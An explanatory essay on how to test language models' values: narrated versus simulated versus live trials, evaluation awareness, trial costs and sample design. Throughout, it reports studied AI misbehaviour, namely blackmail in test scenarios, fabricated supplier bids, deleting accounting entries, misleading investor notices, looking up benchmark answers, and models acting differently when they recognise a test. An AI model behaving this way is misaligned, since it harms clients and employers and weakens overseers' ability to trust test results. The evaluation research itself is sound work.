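# Realism, sample size and scenario coverage in tests of language models' values

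## Narrated choices, simulated enactments and real consequences

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to the text it receives. Companies increasingly connect these models to tools, such as an e-mail account or a payment system, so that they can carry out work as well as write about it. A model used in this way is usually called an agent. An agent that handles money or correspondence will eventually face a conflict between values, such as honesty towards a customer and loyalty to an employer. To find out which value prevails, researchers can ask the model what it would do, watch it act in a simulated workplace, or let it act in a real one. More realistic tests come closer to the behaviour researchers care about, but each trial costs more, so the same budget covers fewer trials and fewer kinds of situation.

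In an invented case, an agent keeps the accounts of a small design firm. While closing the books for March, it discovers that it charged a client twice for the same six hours of work and that the client paid without noticing. If the agent reports the error, the firm will have to refund $600 in a month when it is short of cash. If the agent stays silent, the firm keeps the money and probably nobody will find out.

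### The same conflict at three levels

The easiest test to run is a *narrated choice*. The researcher puts the story into a paragraph, adds a question, and records whether the model says it would report the error. The ledger is fictional and the answer has no consequences. Some papers describe such answers as "revealed" preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their "revealed" preferences, but they took those preferences from written dilemmas, so no model acted on anything. Whether the models could answer "depends" also strongly affected how well the two agreed.

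In a *simulated enactment*, the model acts through tools and receives results, but nothing outside the test changes. For example, a researcher builds a mailbox, a ledger and a refund function, then gives the agent an ordinary task, such as closing the March books. The agent faces a conflict only if it opens an invoice and notices that some hours were billed twice. It may then write to the client, raise the matter with the business owner, or carry on. If it writes to the client, a script or a second model replies.

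The agent may also never reach the decision. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same conflicts in three forms: a bare choice between two answers, a one-turn scenario, and a mailbox to explore with tools. Harmful actions appeared in 48% of responses when the model described its next step in the one-turn scenario but in 3% of mailbox runs, largely because 84% of the mailbox runs ended with the model neither taking nor refusing the harmful action. The accounting agent could likewise close the books without opening the invoice. Its silence would then be an oversight, and a researcher would be wrong to score it as dishonesty. A narrated choice avoids this problem because the paragraph given to the model points out the error.

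Some existing simulations are close to the invented case. Andon Labs, which has agents run small businesses, built one in which a model uses e-mail and money tools to manage a vending machine business for a simulated year. Slides from an Andon Labs talk that AI Engineer (2026) published show a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. The model's written reasoning includes the question of whether to send it at all. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was winding up his company. At his request, the model deleted a line from the accounts recording a $35,000 transfer to him, but it later refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

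A *live enactment* changes something real, such as money, files or a person's situation. Here the design firm and its client are real, and $600 stays in the wrong bank account until somebody sends it back. The researcher needs the firm's consent and a plan for repaying the client if the agent stays silent. Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, which give an idea of the scale possible at this level. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the network was small enough for people to check almost every customer interaction by hand.

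Each level has higher *consequence fidelity* than the one before, meaning that the consequences of a model's choice more closely resemble those it would have outside the test. Results at one level do not automatically hold at higher ones. When Claude Opus 5 earned a record balance in the vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautioned that this did not prove the model would behave the same way in a real business.

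### What the researcher gives up

A narrated trial ends when the model answers, and a researcher can run thousands in parallel. A simulated month-end may take the agent dozens of steps, and a live one has to wait for banks and clients to respond. Researchers can therefore run fewer of these slower trials. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first tested whether a model would blackmail an executive in a setup where the model operated a desktop computer with a simulated e-mail program. It found this method "too cumbersome for running hundreds of experiments" and switched to text prompts for the wider study, which covered 16 models with 100 runs each.

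More realistic tests are also harder to vary. To learn whether the agent behaves differently when the sum is $60,000, a researcher changes one figure in the narrated version. In the simulation, the invoice, ledger, bank statement and client's e-mails must all match the new figure, or the agent will find an unintended discrepancy. In the live version, someone must put $60,000 of real money at risk.

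The three kinds of test also differ in how easily they can be repeated. A narrated choice leaves nothing to reset, and a simulation can restart from a saved copy, but a test with real consequences may be impossible to repeat exactly. For example, a real client who has read an e-mail about double billing will probably check the next invoice more carefully, so a second trial with her would be a slightly different situation.

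### Evaluation awareness

One reason to accept these losses is that models can often distinguish tests from real work. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. The accounting agent might recognize a test because the ledger has only twelve entries, or because every message in the mailbox concerns the disputed invoice.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This measures how well models can recognize tests when asked, and is weaker evidence of whether they consider the question unprompted. Counting only the runs in which a model voices suspicion would undercount recognition, since a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation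 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open-weight models (models whose inner workings anyone can inspect) differs between test prompts and deployment prompts, regardless of what the models write.

Recognising a test could distort a model's result in either direction. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences. In its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, over 500 runs, to judge whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. These figures are only suggestive, because the model sorted the runs itself and whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail. Later experiments that directly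 manipulate awareness have produced conflicting results, so the size of the effect cannot be assumed for a new model. According to the survey of these experiments in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some interventions shift behaviour by amounts and in directions that vary between models, while adding or removing stated suspicion has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

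Researchers therefore make tests more realistic partly as a precaution. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with simulations in which one model plays the surroundings for another. They used extra computation on every action of the simulating model, drafting several versions, criticising them and keeping the most lifelike. They then asked the tested model to compare the simulation with a record of real use. The share of comparisons in which the simulation looked more real rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. A perfect imitation would reach about 50%, so most of the gap remains. The tested models' behaviour also changed. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm embedded in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for.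 When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computation on longer audits instead, they found more troubling behaviour, but in less believable settings.

A model may treat a situation as simulated even when its consequences are real. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which a configuration error let Claude models reach real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic came to doubt that these statements could be taken at face value. Researchers who use live enactments therefore have to check separately whether the model treats them as real.

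### Precise and wrong, or rough and right

A *scenario* is one distinct situation that poses the value conflict, with a particular firm, client and sum of money, such as $600. A *repeat* is a further run of the same scenario with the same model. Repeats are useful because a model can act differently across runs. In Lynch and colleagues' winding-up scenario, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice in one run and refused to send it in another.

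Repeating tests cannot make up for situations that nobody thought to include. *Scenario coverage* is how much of the range of relevant situations the tested scenarios represent. A study of the $600 invoice provides little evidence about an agent that overbills a hospital, or one whose employer already knows about the error. Anthropic's account of its 2026 incidents describes a serious gap in coverage. Its earlier testing had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and more repeats of the existing exercises would not have filled that gap.

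A large study can give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. Suppose an agent would stay silent about the $600 in 30% of cases in real work, but chooses silence in only 10% of narrated trials. A researcher who runs 1,000 narrated trials will nearly always count between 80 and 120 silences and report a rate of 8 to 12%. Suppose a colleague runs only 20 live trials, but they match real work exactly. Her estimate will be unbiased but imprecise, because she will count 6 silences on average but could easily count anywhere from 2 to 10 (10 to 50%) in a single study.

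The scatter from one such study to the next is *sampling variance*, and more trials shrink it. The distance between 10% and 30% is *systematic error*, and a million narrated trials would leave it where it is. A systematic difference between results for the same scenarios at two levels of fidelity is a *fidelity gap*; here the gap between narrated and live results is 20 percentage points. *Mean squared error* combines both kinds of error in one figure:

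mean squared error = (systematic error)² + sampling variance

For a rate *p* estimated from *n* independent trials, the sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

| | 1,000 narrated choices | 20 live enactments |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 10% | 30% |
| Systematic error, squared | 0.20² = 0.0400 | 0 |
| Sampling variance | 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.00009 | 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0401 | 0.0105 |
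| Its square root | about 20 points | about 10 points |

In this case, the small study's typical error is half that of the narrated study. If the fidelity gap were 5 points instead of 20, the narrated study would be more accurate, because its mean squared error would fall to about 0.003. Without an estimate of the gap, a researcher cannot tell which study to run.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It requires *paired scenarios*, each run at two levels of fidelity. Suppose a model stays silent in 5, 10 and 20% of narrated trials of three versions of the overbilling story, and in 25, 30 and 40% of live trials. The correlation is perfect, although every narrated figure is 20 points too low. If the narrated rates were 10, 20 and 30% and the live rates 30, 20 and 10%, the averages would be equal, but the narrated study would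 rank the scenarios in reverse order.

### Deciding what to measure

Whether such an error matters depends on the *target quantity*, the number or fact the study is meant to establish. A firm deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised may want to know how often it would stay silent about the billing errors it is likely to make. This rate is the most demanding target. Any difference between the agent's behavior in the test and in real use directly biases the estimate, and so does a poor choice of scenarios, since common situations have to count for more than rare ones.

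A developer who wants to know where to add safeguards may need only a ranking of scenarios by how likely silence is, for example whether it is more likely when the sum is small or when the owner has complained about cash. A gap of 20 points in every scenario would not change that ranking, but a gap that is wide for small sums and narrow for large ones could reverse it.

Buyers comparing products care about how the models rank. The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use cancels out only if it is about the same for each model, and the differences in test recognition that Li and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt this. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario and warn that this is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models by how often it occurs. If two models stay silent in 30% and 50% of cases, a study with 20 runs of each will tie them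 or put them in the wrong order about one time in eight.

If the aim is only to learn whether a model ever takes an action, such as staying silent, one well-documented live case is enough to show that it does, whatever the average. A narrated case shows only that the model will say it would stay silent. Showing that a model never stays silent is much harder. Twenty runs without silence are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and a researcher needs some 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs once in a hundred. Testing the scenarios where the action is most likely helps. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios in which models fail, which is a sensible way to find out whether a behaviour exists, but their percentages therefore cannot serve as rates for ordinary work.

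## What a trial costs at each level, and how to lower the price

Once researchers have settled what to measure, they can work out how many trials the budget allows. The cost of a study is roughly:

total cost = scenarios × (building cost + repeats × cost per run) + overheads

The *building cost* is the cost of preparing one scenario before the first run, whether the scenario is a paragraph or a full set of matching accounts. The *cost per run* is mainly the charge for using the model, which companies bill by the *token*, a chunk of text slightly shorter than an average word. The overheads are reading the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did), containment (stopping the agent from reaching anything it should not touch), resetting the test environment between runs, and waiting for people or banks to respond.

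### Prices for the accounting example

The prices below for the overbilling case are invented. They include a share of the overheads and apply only if every run reaches the decision about the $600.

| | Narrated choice | Simulated enactment | Live enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building one scenario | $0.90 | $40 | $1,000 |
| One run | $0.01 | $2 | $50 |
| Repeats | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost per scenario | $1 | $50 | $1,250 |
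| Scenarios for $10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 8 |
| Trials for $10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

Ninety cents would pay for a language model to draft a variation on the story and for a person to check it for about a minute. Forty dollars would pay for a person to spend roughly an hour correcting books that a language model has drafted. The $1,000 for a live scenario covers finding a willing firm, agreeing terms with it and preparing its accounts. The $600 is not a cost of the test, since it belongs to the client either way.

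Building a scenario makes up 90% of its price at the narrated level and 80% at the other two, so cheaper models save relatively little. Cutting the cost of a simulated run from $2 to $1 would raise the number of scenarios that $10,000 covers from 200 to 222, while cutting the cost of building each one from $40 to $20 would raise it to 333. These proportions depend on the number of repeats, and five or ten is only a starting point.

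### What published tests have cost

The invented figure of $2 per simulated run is close to the actual cost in one large study. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The tasks measure abilities such as repairing software or handling airline bookings, but an agent facing a conflict of values would use similar tools, and its runs would cost about the same.

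Costs vary widely around that average. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running one agent on the airline benchmark cost from $0.31 to $180. Much of the difference comes from the price of the model. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. The cost also depends on the *scaffold*, the program that passes tool results to the model and prompts it to continue. Hugging Face cites a comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. A researcher studying a particular model cannot switch to a cheaper one, and she can use a leaner scaffold only if the firm that will use the agent would choose it too.

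Long simulations cost even more. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) described the first version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, in which most runs used around 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. At the input prices that Kapoor and colleagues recorded later that year, 25 million tokens would cost $2.50 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $375 with Claude Opus 4.1. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, which was few for such erratic behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476.

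Those models are now outdated, but the benchmark still averages five runs per model. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Shorter agent runs also still cost about a dollar or two each. On Google's *Android Bench*, a set of 100 programming tasks, leading models cost between about $100 and $138 per pass in August 2026, or $1.00 to $1.38 a task. The benchmarks differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Still, falling token prices have not necessarily made runs almost free, since agents can use the cheaper tokens to work for longer.

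Hugging Face calculates that running everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The leaderboard is incomplete even with mostly single runs. By October 2026 it had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, but only nine models appeared on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the missing combinations of model and benchmark to the expense of testing agents.

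Researchers can save money by dropping tasks that add little information. Hugging Face reports that question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. The savings are far smaller for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks, and its method of keeping only medium-difficulty tasks cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Because the method is designed to preserve rankings, a firm that wants to know how often its agent would stay silent also needs the easy and hard tasks.

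Preparation time has fallen more clearly. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software that cut this to hours. Running agents on hundreds of machines at once cut testing time from weeks to hours. The equivalent for the accounting simulation is a reusable mailbox and ledger that a researcher can load with new firms and invoices.

A narrated choice can cost almost nothing to run. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made models answer with a single token. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every possible one, and these scores give the probability of each answer. One run therefore shows how often the model would choose each answer, which ten repeats could only estimate. The method requires access to the scores, which many companies do not fully provide, and it leaves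 the model no room to reason before it answers. In the accounting example, it would only lower the price of a narrated scenario from $1 to $0.91.

### Reading, guarding and waiting

A person or a model has to read what the agents did. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect their records, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They had already paid for the runs when they discovered that one scaffold had been leaking information to the agents. In the accounting simulation, a researcher needs the transcript to tell deliberate silence from an oversight.

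Paying a person $30 an hour to spend ten minutes reading the transcript of each of the 1,000 simulated trials would cost $5,000, half the total budget. The price of $2 a run therefore depends on having a language model read the transcripts and a person check a sample.

Even a machine reader can cost more than the agent it checks. Hugging Face cites PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research. One attempt cost about $400 in model use, and grading it cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with a stronger one. A cheap reader may be able to tell whether the accounting agent wrote to the client, but it could miss that the e-mail mentions only "a small adjustment" and never explains that she paid twice. Andon Labs found it unsustainable to check all of its agents' output by hand, so it has other agents monitor them as they work. The monitors look for clear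 cases of harmful behaviour, so they might miss a carefully worded omission.

A narrated choice needs little containment, because the model has no tools. A simulated accounting agent needs a computer that cannot reach real mailboxes or banks, and a live one needs a limit on payments and a person who can stop them. Live tests also have costs that cheaper models won't remove. When a single Claude agent ran Anthropic's real shop, it did badly financially, and the sponsor of such a test has to cover the losses. The founders of Andon Labs told the podcast Latent Space about Luna, a physical shop run by an AI, which has human employees and a three-year lease. Rent and wages must be paid even in months when the agent faces no choice worth studying.

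Live trials also take time, and a larger budget can't always shorten the wait. A firm closes its books once a month, so five live repeats with the same client would take five months. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a service without notice, so the fifth month's result could come from a different model. Working with five similar clients at once avoids the delay but makes the repeats less alike.

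### Making the model do the task it picks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) added a consequence to the narrated choice at very low cost by requiring the model to do the task it picked. They showed 20 models pairs of tasks, and each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then started work. One experiment paired a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically. Another paired two questions to answer, and a third paired two pieces of professional work, for example from real estate or health care.

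In Wang and colleagues' study, each model made about 2,520 choices. The whole study cost around $800, or roughly 1.6 cents per choice, which is close to the hypothetical one cent for a narrated run and less than a hundredth of the price of a simulated one. The researchers did not have to build a simulated environment, because the consequence of each choice was the work itself.

They also saved money by cutting off the professional work after 300 tokens. The models had no information about this limit when they chose, so it could not affect the choice. A limit that takes effect before the decision is riskier. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute shows that raising an agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears. An accounting agent that reached such a limit before opening the invoice could appear to have chosen to stay silent.

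The design revealed some preferences that bear on values. Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and they chose the shorter version more often when a job was tedious than when it was creative. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used the same method on models whose values they had altered. They trained copies of one model on documents that described AI users in different ways, then offered each copy tasks that would benefit different people. The original model preferred helping its user to helping a third party, with a score of 1.57 on a scale where zero means no preference. In a copy trained on descriptions of exploitative users, the score fell to 0.15. The method can therefore detect a change that researchers deliberately produced, although the results were less clear in a second model.

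In the overbilling case, the method would have the agent choose between an e-mail that tells the client about the error and a routine monthly statement that leaves it out, then write the one it chose. This would expose a model that promises to be open but writes an evasive e-mail, although the client would never read what the model wrote.

Wang and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness threatens their results less than it threatens other tests, because a model that recognises the test still has to do the work. This is persuasive for preferences about work, such as a dislike of tedious sorting, but less so for the overbilling case. The important consequence there is whether a client gets her $600 back, and a model that recognises the test can infer that no client exists.

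It is also unclear how much the work matters to a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted about 94% of further choices. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to encourage better work and found no reliable effect. A model can choose consistently between two outcomes without working harder to get the one it prefers.

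Forced choices are also vulnerable to order bias. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between pieces of professional work, the odds were 257 to 1 that it would pick the first one listed, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and corrected for the bias statistically. A researcher who always lists the option to disclose first could mistake this bias for honesty.

### Carrying out a few choices at random

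Experimental economists have a similar problem with human participants. Paying for every decision is expensive, so they often ask for many decisions and pay for one, which they draw at random. Suppose a participant makes *N* choices, each equally likely to be the one that counts, and *u*(*x*) is the value she places on option *x*. The expected value of her choices is:

[*u*(*x*₁) + *u*(*x*₂) + … + *u*(*x*ₙ)] / *N*, where *n* = *N*

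Each choice affects only its own term in the sum, so the participant does best by treating each decision as if it were the only one. The experimenter pays once instead of *N* times.

The argument assumes that she believes the draw is real and considers each decision separately. Either assumption may be false, and economists such as Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden have studied the method's validity since at least the 1990s. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their design, although the models they tested had to start on every task they chose.

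For the accounting agent, a researcher could draw one scenario in ten to run live and simulate the rest. She would make the draw in advance, because a live scenario needs a real client from the start, and tell the agent truthfully that one case in ten is real. The average price per scenario would be:

0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $1,250 = $170

With $10,000, a tester could run eight scenarios if all of them were live, or 58 if about six were live and the rest simulated. If the agent took a one-in-ten chance of harming a client as seriously as the economists' argument requires, the tester could also learn from the 52 or so simulated scenarios how it behaves when the stakes are real.

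Making a random draw of which decisions count may not work with a model as it does with people. A human participant gets nothing from the decisions that the experimenter does not draw, so they can be ignored when choosing. A model may treat a simulated case as having consequences of its own. If training has taught it to behave well whenever somebody might be grading it, a 90% chance of being graded could influence it more than a 10% chance that the client is real. Telling the model about the draw also reminds it that it is in an experiment, which would not happen in ordinary work.

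The simulated cases must also look exactly like the live ones. If the agent can tell from an unusually tidy ledger that a case is simulated, the draw no longer gives that case any stakes. If it mistakes a live case for a simulation, the researcher has paid $1,250 for a realistic consequence that the agent did not believe in.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* came close to this method. Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of people, without consulting them during the trading. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but participants exchanged goods on the basis of only one, which saved three rounds of real exchanges. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, Anthropic revealed which version was real only when the experiment was over. However, Anthropic designated a whole market as real, whereas the economists' method draws individual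 decisions. Keeping the human participants uncertain is also not enough to make the agents treat every version as real.

### Emulated tools and people

Building a simulation is the largest part of its cost, so a researcher can save the most by handing that work to a second language model. She describes the ledger, the bank and the refund function to this model, which writes the result each time the agent uses one of them. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, emulated tools this way to look for risky behaviour in agents.

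Language models that simulate tools have difficulty keeping the stored records correct. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current contents of a simulated system and a tool's program code, asked each model to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the records, and checked the predictions by running the code. The models got the records right in 97 to 100% of cases where the action should have left them unchanged, but accuracy fell sharply when something had to change. DeepSeek-V3.2 updated the records correctly in 22% of cases that needed one or two changes and in 8.5% of cases that needed three to six. Its replies matched the tool's real reply much more often, in 80% and 76.5% of those cases respectively.

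This is a serious problem for the overbilling case. A $600 refund should change the invoice, the client's account, the ledger and the bank balance. An emulator might confirm the refund but leave the bank balance as it was. An agent that checks its work would see the money still there and might send the refund again. The researcher wanted to observe the agent's honesty, but she would be observing its response to a faulty bank. Liu and colleagues used a strict standard, counting one wrong entry as a failure, and ran the models without extended reasoning. Even so, their results are evidence against trusting an emulator to keep accounts without help.

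Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to predict such changes. It updated records more accurately than any of the seven general models, and using it to help generate environments cut costs by more than 90%. Those environments were for training agents, so the saving may not apply to a test of values. A 90% saving would reduce the cost of building a simulated scenario from $40 to $4, and $10,000 would cover 714 scenarios instead of 200.

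It is safer to have an ordinary program track the money and records, and to use a language model only for the correspondence. Vending-Bench worked roughly this way. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies using information about real companies, and a formula that used GPT-4o's estimates determined how much customers bought.

Emulated people have weaknesses too. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared simulated customers with real participants from four countries on a set of retail tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on real people, the simulations made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. In the accounting test, a simulated owner might accept the agent's decision to refund the client, where a real owner with wages to pay might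 argue for an hour. A cheap way to check for this kind of problem is to run some scenarios with two different models in the owner's role. If the agent's honesty depends on which model plays the owner, the result is partly a product of the simulation. Even if it doesn't, both simulated owners may be more accommodating than a real one.

### Restarting just before the decision

Much of the work in a simulated month-end has nothing to do with the double billing. A researcher can let the agent do this work once, save the state when it opens the invoice, and start further repeats from that point. The saved state has to include the ledger, the mailbox, and everything the model has read and written so far.

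Suppose $1.50 of the $2 for a run is spent before the decision, and the remaining $0.50 covers the rest, including having the model reread the saved transcript. Five complete runs cost $10. Running the model up to the decision once and continuing from there five times costs $1.50 + 5 × $0.50 = $4. This lowers the price of the scenario from $50 to $44, so $10,000 covers 227 scenarios instead of 200. The gain is modest because building each scenario still costs $40.

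The saving is much larger when agents often fail to reach the decision, as in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox test, where the model reached it in 16% of runs. If the accounting agent reached its decision at that rate, a researcher would need about 31 complete runs to observe five decisions, at a cost of $62.50. With a saved state, she would need about six runs to reach the decision once ($12.50) and four continuations from that point ($2), or $14.50 in total. Saved states also lower the cost of long simulations. If a refund dispute arises in the last month of a simulated year, starting from the beginning means paying for eleven uneventful months each time.

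The weakness is that all the repeats share one history. If the agent happened to read the owner's complaint about cash before it opened the invoice, every repeat starts from that order of events, and their results will be more alike than those of five complete runs. Saving states from several runs reduces this problem. The states should come from the model under test, because another model's history may contain decisions the tested model would never have made.

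Restarting also removes the chance that the agent misses the error. Suppose it notices the double billing in 16% of month-ends and, when it notices, stays silent 30% of the time. Continuations from the saved state would estimate the 30%. In complete runs, the agent would deliberately stay silent in about 5% of month-ends, but the client would remain overcharged in about 89%, mostly because the agent missed the error. A researcher studying honesty may want the 30% figure, while the firm that has to answer to its clients needs the 89%.

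A live enactment cannot be restarted, but a firm could copy its books and correspondence at the moment its agent discovers a real error, and a researcher could run the repeats from that copy. If the firm and its clients agreed to share their records, the researcher would have a realistic ledger without the cost of inventing one. The repeats would still be simulated enactments, because a refund made in the copied books would never reach the client.

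## Choosing between more repeats and more scenarios

Once a scenario exists, running it again is cheap. A researcher who has spent $40 on the design firm's simulated books can send the agent through them again for $2, so she may want to do 200 runs and report a sample of 200. If the agent stays silent about the $600 in 60 of those runs (30%), the usual formula gives a standard error (the square root of the sampling variance) of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%.

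That interval is correct for this invoice. But suppose the agent rarely stays silent when the client is a charity, nearly always does when the owner has told it to stop raising small matters, and averages 50% across all the billing errors it might meet. That average is far outside the interval, and another 1,000 runs on this invoice would only narrow the interval around 30%.

### Two sources of variance

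Results vary because the agent does not always do the same thing in the same scenario, and also because its tendency to stay silent differs between scenarios. For *k* scenarios with *m* repeats each, the variance of the average is:

variance = between-scenario variance / *k* + within-scenario variance / (*km*)

Extra repeats shrink only the within-scenario part. Extra scenarios shrink both.

Suppose the rates of silence in the overbilling scenarios average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.30, which spreads them over most of the range from never to always. The between-scenario variance is 0.30², or 0.09. The within-scenario variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all scenarios, which comes to 0.16. Two hundred runs then give very different precision depending on how the researcher divides them:

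| Scenarios × repeats | Between-scenario part | Within-scenario part | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 200 | 0.09000 | 0.0008 | 0.301 | 3 |
| 10 × 20 | 0.00900 | 0.0008 | 0.099 | 26 |
| 40 × 5 | 0.00225 | 0.0008 | 0.055 | 82 |
| 200 × 1 | 0.00045 | 0.0008 | 0.035 | 200 |

The last column gives the number of runs, each in a fresh scenario, that would be equally precise. With ten scenarios that number can never exceed 28, however many repeats the researcher pays for. The share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, here 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, is the *intraclass correlation*, and it gives the same result directly:

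equivalent independent runs = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.36]

How the runs are divided between repeats and scenarios also affects the chance of seeing the agent stay silent at least once. Suppose it always stays silent in one scenario out of twenty and never in the others. If all 200 runs use a single scenario, the chance of seeing any silence is 5%. With ten scenarios, the chance is 40%, and with 200 it is almost 100%. If silence is equally likely in every scenario, the division makes no difference.

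Running one scenario 200 times is sensible if the question is about that scenario. For example, a firm that has found a particular error and wants to know what its agent will do about it doesn't need to sample other scenarios.

### Scenarios as a random sample

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. A reading experiment might time 40 people reading 20 words, and for years researchers treated the people as a sample but the words as if no others existed. Herbert Clark criticised this practice in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) recounts his argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do. Clark proposed a statistical test that allows for variation in both people and language materials, and his paper helped establish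 the expectation that a result should hold beyond the particular materials used.

Barr and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an imaginary pet-food trial. Its 56 measured meals look like more evidence than they are, because only seven cats ate them.

Ignoring the variation between items can produce false discoveries as well as overconfident averages. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Tests that ignored one source of variation reported an effect, in extreme cases, at least ten times as often as they should have. Suppose a researcher using the accounting example writes ten scenarios with small sums and ten different ones with large sums, and runs each 20 times. If the size of the sum makes no difference to the agent but she treats every run as independent, she will find a significant difference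 at the 5% level in about 48% of such studies, nearly ten times the intended rate.

She can do better by running each scenario with both a small and a large sum and comparing the results within that scenario. But the effect of the sum may vary between scenarios. A larger sum might make the agent more honest towards a hospital and less honest towards a bank. Barr and colleagues found that an analysis can produce very high rates of false positives if it lets items differ in their average but not in how they respond to the treatment. A simple safeguard is to calculate one difference per scenario and treat those differences as the data.

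*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a note on research traditions in psychology, concludes that adding people to an experiment increases power (the chance of detecting a real effect) more than giving the same people more trials. In a test of one model, scenarios correspond to people and repeats to trials. Repeats are most useful where single trials are noisy, as with reaction times and brain recordings, which often vary more within a person than between people. The accounting agent also varies more within scenarios than between them (0.16 against 0.09), but a run in a new scenario still adds more information than a repeat.

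*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. In its worked example, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, close to the figures for the accounting agent. With a fixed set of questions, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking each four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

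The assumption of a random draw is optimistic, because the researcher writes the billing errors that occur to her rather than sampling from a complete list. The standard error therefore covers only the variation among scenarios she might have written.

Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness enters its choice of words, as a substitute for repeats. At a temperature of zero, an agent that would stay silent in 40% of runs of one scenario and 60% of runs of another may appear never to stay silent in the first and always to stay silent in the second. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats cannot reduce that variance. The rounding can also shift the average, in another of Miller's examples from 67% to 75%.

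### The best number of repeats

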